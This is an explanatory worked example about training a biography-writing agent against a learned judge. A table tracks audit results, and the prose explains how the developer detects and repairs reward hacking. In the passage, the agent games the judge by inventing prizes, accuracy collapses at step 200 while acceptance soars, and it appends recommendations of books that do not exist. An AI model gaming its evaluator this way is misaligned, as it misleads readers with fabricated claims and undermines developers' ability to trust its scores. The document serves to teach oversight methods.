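Suppose a developer trains an agent to write biographies and has people check 300 new ones at each audit. A biography counts as correct if it has no false claims and covers the main events.

| Step | Accepted by judge | Correct | False-positive rate | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 40% | 20% | 8 points | Begin |
| 50 | 57% | 50% | 22% | 7 points | Continue |
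| 100 | 72% | 55% | 47% | 17 points | Repair |
| 100, repaired judge | 61% | 55% | 24% | 6 points | Resume |
| 150 | 67% | 61% | 28% | 6 points | Continue |
| 200 | 85% | 52% | 75% | 33 points | Roll back to 150 and repair |
| 200, second attempt | 68% | 63% | 27% | 5 points | Continue |
| 250 | 68% | 62% | 29% | 6 points | Stop |

At step 100, the agent is still improving, but the gap has grown by 10 points. The developer pauses training and runs an attacker, which finds that the judge gives higher scores to biographies with invented prizes. People confirm the attacker's examples, and the developer retrains the judge on them along with accurate biographies that mention real prizes. Without the accurate biographies, the judge might learn to reject any mention of a prize.

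At step 200, the judge accepts more work than ever, but accuracy has fallen by 9 points. The developer goes back to the agent from step 150. People confirm the faults in the failed version's worst biographies, and the developer uses those biographies to repair the judge again. The second attempt avoids the collapse, but accuracy is no longer clearly rising. The developer stops at step 250 and keeps the second attempt's version from step 200, since the last 50 steps brought no measurable benefit.

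The eight audits use 2,400 biographies, which take 400 hours to check at ten minutes each. A developer with less money would have to run smaller audits, which would detect only larger changes.

For the final test, new readers check 300 biographies written from unused prompts. They prefer the trained agent's work to the original agent's, but notice that nine biographies end by recommending a book that doesn't exist. The earlier graders had checked only claims about the person's life. The agent fails the test. The developer extends the standard to cover recommended books and repairs the judge before training again. The next final test needs another set of unused prompts.
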